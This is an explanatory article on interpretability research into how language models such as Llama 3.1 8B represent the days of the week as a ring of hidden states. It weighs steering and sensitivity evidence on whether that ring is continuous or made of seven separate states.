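$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{50}\ \min_{q}\Bigl(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Bigr),$$

where $p(t)$ is the output at position $t$ and $q$ can be any point on the output curve. The sum is zero if the output never leaves that curve.

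| Measurement | Weekdays, curve | Weekdays, straight line | Months, curve | Months, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distances along the output curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Departure from the output curve | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |

Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Moving along straight lines made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made tokens that are not days more likely than any single day.

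Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching for hidden states that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, and the resulting path bent towards the curve in the hidden states, matching it with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The search did not use the hidden-state curve, so the match is harder to dismiss as a product of the fitting.

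These experiments provide good evidence for following the ring when steering between distant days, but much less evidence about the arcs between neighboring days. The curve from Monday to Thursday is built to pass through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so those days should appear along the way, while a straight line misses them. The order of the answers therefore follows from the arrangement of the seven points, regardless of what lies between them.

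The standard of comparison is also partly an interpolation. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, the hidden states and the outputs both form seven clusters, and the researchers fitted a curve through each set. For the correlation of 0.99, they compared the seven averages and four interpolated points between every pair of days, so 84 of the 91 points came from the curves. If the model's outputs stay close to the output curve, the model gives a mixture of two days when it is steered halfway between them. This does not show whether the model ever produces such a halfway state without steering.

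### Steps instead of a slope

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim tested the continuity claim directly. They built the same kind of curve but steered much earlier, at the weekday token in layer 2. Their prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided calendar questions in the main experiment because the model must answer them with a day, which might force the states into seven groups. Weekdays receive 74 per cent of the probability at the end of a calendar question, but only 2 per cent at the end of these sentences.

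Over equal steps around the ring, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so a graph of the total change looks like a staircase. The same pattern appeared in the hidden states of later layers and grew stronger with depth.

Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in the layer 2 state $x$ changes the state $h$ that the model reaches in layer 28 at the end of the sentence. The Jacobian matrix contains the rate of change of every coordinate of $h$ with respect to every coordinate of $x$, and its Frobenius norm summarises them in one number:

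$$\lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}.$$

Earlier studies found that states produced by real inputs can lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, with steep boundaries between them. If only the seven days are natural states, sensitivity to small changes should be lowest at the days and higher on the arcs between them. Measurements in Llama 3.1 8B showed seven such minima, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel and gave the paper its title.

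The next table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between the days than at the days themselves. The readings are from layer 28 in Llama and Mistral and layer 42 in GPT-2 XL.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
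| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only along the ring. A large contrast there is weak evidence of plateaus on its own, because a model that reads a continuous angle and must then output one day would also respond most strongly near the boundary between two days. The other directions are more informative because moving along them does not bring the state closer to another day. In those directions, the contrast is modest in Llama, somewhat larger in Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

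### What could lie on the arcs

Even if the output changes in steps, the representation could still be continuous if real text produces hidden states on the arcs between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues looked for such text in three ways, all in Llama 3.1 8B.

The first test used clock times, in sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Monday." At the weekday token, the first principal component mostly tracked the hour, while the second and third contained the ring of days. The variation between hours was almost perpendicular to the ring, with 99.8 per cent of it outside the plane of the days.

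The small remainder matched what Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. Early times moved the state towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the week were a continuous, evenly spaced ring with noon at each day's average position, 11 pm would lie about 24 degrees past noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts about as large as those from the time phrases.

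One experiment tested whether the model uses the shift. It used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moved the state at "Wednesday" along the ring, and measured the average predicted hour. On a continuous ring, moving halfway to the next day would correspond to twelve hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push off the ring, along the direction that separates "late" phrases from "early" ones, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse push moved it 1.8 hours earlier. The model therefore has a usable representation of the time of day at that token, and it lies outside the ring. This is the most convincing of the experiments because the successful push rules out the explanation that steering at this token cannot affect the hour.

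The arcs might instead represent uncertainty. Wurgaft and colleagues mention that people who get the current day wrong usually name a neighbouring one, and a model's uncertainty could also be mostly between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that divide an event between two days in varying proportions, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They read the layer 28 hidden state at the final full stop.

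As the two days became more equally likely, the state moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. With an even split, it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the prompt indicated only one day, but its angle to the nearest spoke had hardly changed. When the prompt made the other day more likely, most states were on that day's spoke instead. Averaging all the states for an even split would have been misleading, because the average of two clusters on different spokes lies between them even if no single state does.

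This agrees with the cone Engels and colleagues described, in which distance from the centre reflects how strongly the weekday feature is active. It also fits a result from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped calendar questions by interval length, up to 20 days. The model was less certain about longer intervals, and in layer 70 each group formed its own circle, stacked with the others into a curved cylinder. In both cases, greater uncertainty moves the state across the ring or off it, rather than from one day towards the next.

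The uncertainty experiment is weakest for neighbouring days, where the continuity claim is most interesting. For days two or three steps apart, the states formed two clear clusters. For neighbours such as Monday and Tuesday, the spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, so it would be hard to rule out a few states on the arc between them.

### Weekdays in web text

The last search required no guess about what the arcs might mean. The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto it.

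The states formed seven separate clusters once the researchers removed the shift common to all seven days in each excerpt. Before this correction, the ring looked well filled, because the typical distance of a state from the average for its day was 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. But the words before the day might have moved the whole ring without turning it. To check, the researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states. The typical distance fell to 0.23 radii.

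The subtraction removes any shift that all the days share, but it would not have hidden a rotation, because a ring that turns about its centre keeps the same average. If "late in the evening on" had turned the ring by half a step, the states would still have landed between the clusters. The point halfway to the next day is about 0.45 radii away, roughly twice the remaining scatter, so some excerpts may come fairly close to it, but they do not fill the arcs.

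The search covers only the names of the seven days, so it provides no evidence about words such as "weekend", which may have a position between two days without being a time or an uncertain weekday.

### Why the two groups saw different outputs

Gupta and colleagues repeated their steering experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' calendar questions, so the wording of the prompts cannot explain the disagreement. The questions have two places to steer a day, and the two groups had used different ones.

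| | Day named in the question | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the ring represents | The starting day | The answer |
| Accuracy of reading that day in layer 2 | 100% | 12%, about the same as guessing |
| Success of steering | About 70% up to layer 14, zero by layer 22 | Zero until layer 18, 83% by layer 31 |
| Change in output along the ring | In steps, when steering in layer 2 | Smooth, when steering in layer 28 |

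Little computation remains between layer 28 and the output scores, so the scores change almost in proportion to changes in the hidden state. Suppose Monday's score is 4 higher than Tuesday's at Monday's position and 4 lower at Tuesday's position, and the difference changes evenly in between. If we consider only these two days, Tuesday's probability is 2 per cent at Monday's position, 12 per cent a quarter of the way to Tuesday's, 50 per cent halfway and 98 per cent at Tuesday's. The probability changes smoothly whether or not the model uses the halfway state to represent anything.

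A state in layer 2 still has to pass through most of the network. If the later layers made the difference between the Monday and Tuesday scores five times larger, Tuesday's probability would be only 2 per cent two fifths of the way from Monday to Tuesday, and 98 per cent three fifths of the way. The output would then stay near Monday, switch quickly and stay near Tuesday.

This explanation fits how the staircase sharpened from layer to layer after steering in layer 2. It also means the two sets of measurements do not contradict each other. Either kind of ring should produce smooth output after a late intervention, so such output is not evidence for continuity.

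The two interventions differ in more than depth, since they are applied at different tokens and affect different days. A fully matched test is impossible because the answer is not yet present at the last token in layer 2. Steering the starting day in successive layers, from 2 to about 14, keeps the token fixed, but the intervention soon stops working beyond that point.

### How strong the case for seven states is

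Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the states a model produces naturally. The seven sensitivity minima are consistent with seven separate states, but would not establish them without the searches for text on the arcs.

Another weakness is that the curve may be in the wrong place. Both groups drew it through seven averages, but the model may have meaningful intermediate states elsewhere. High sensitivity on the curve would then show only that the curve misses them. The researchers reply that this possibility is a reason not to trust a fitted curve. The web text results partly address the problem because they come from states the model produced without steering, but they cover only the plane of the ring.

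The output vocabulary also exaggerates the staircase, but does not fully explain it. The seven day names are separate tokens, and their scores change a great deal as the state moves around the ring, even in sentences where a day is a very unlikely next word. Excluding these tokens from the output made the effect much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not day names, and their output vectors were not unusually similar to those of the days.

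The evidence also comes from different models. The sensitivity results cover three models, but the experiments on time, uncertainty and web text cover only Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues saw the early and late shifts in Mistral 7B. The same shifts appeared in Llama, where they had no effect on the predicted hour. This makes a different outcome in Mistral unlikely, but nobody has run the hour experiment on that model.

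Joshua Engels and Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the original weekday study, and Thomas Fel, a senior author on the manifold steering paper, commented on a draft of *Spokes, not a Ring*. Neither paper's team appears to have published a reply.

For weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion may not extend to other rings, because weekdays are discrete. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so a language model has little need to represent one. They suggest colour as a better test, since it varies continuously. The calendar year would be another, because a model that places dates on a circle could represent 2 to 31 January as points between 1 January and 1 February.
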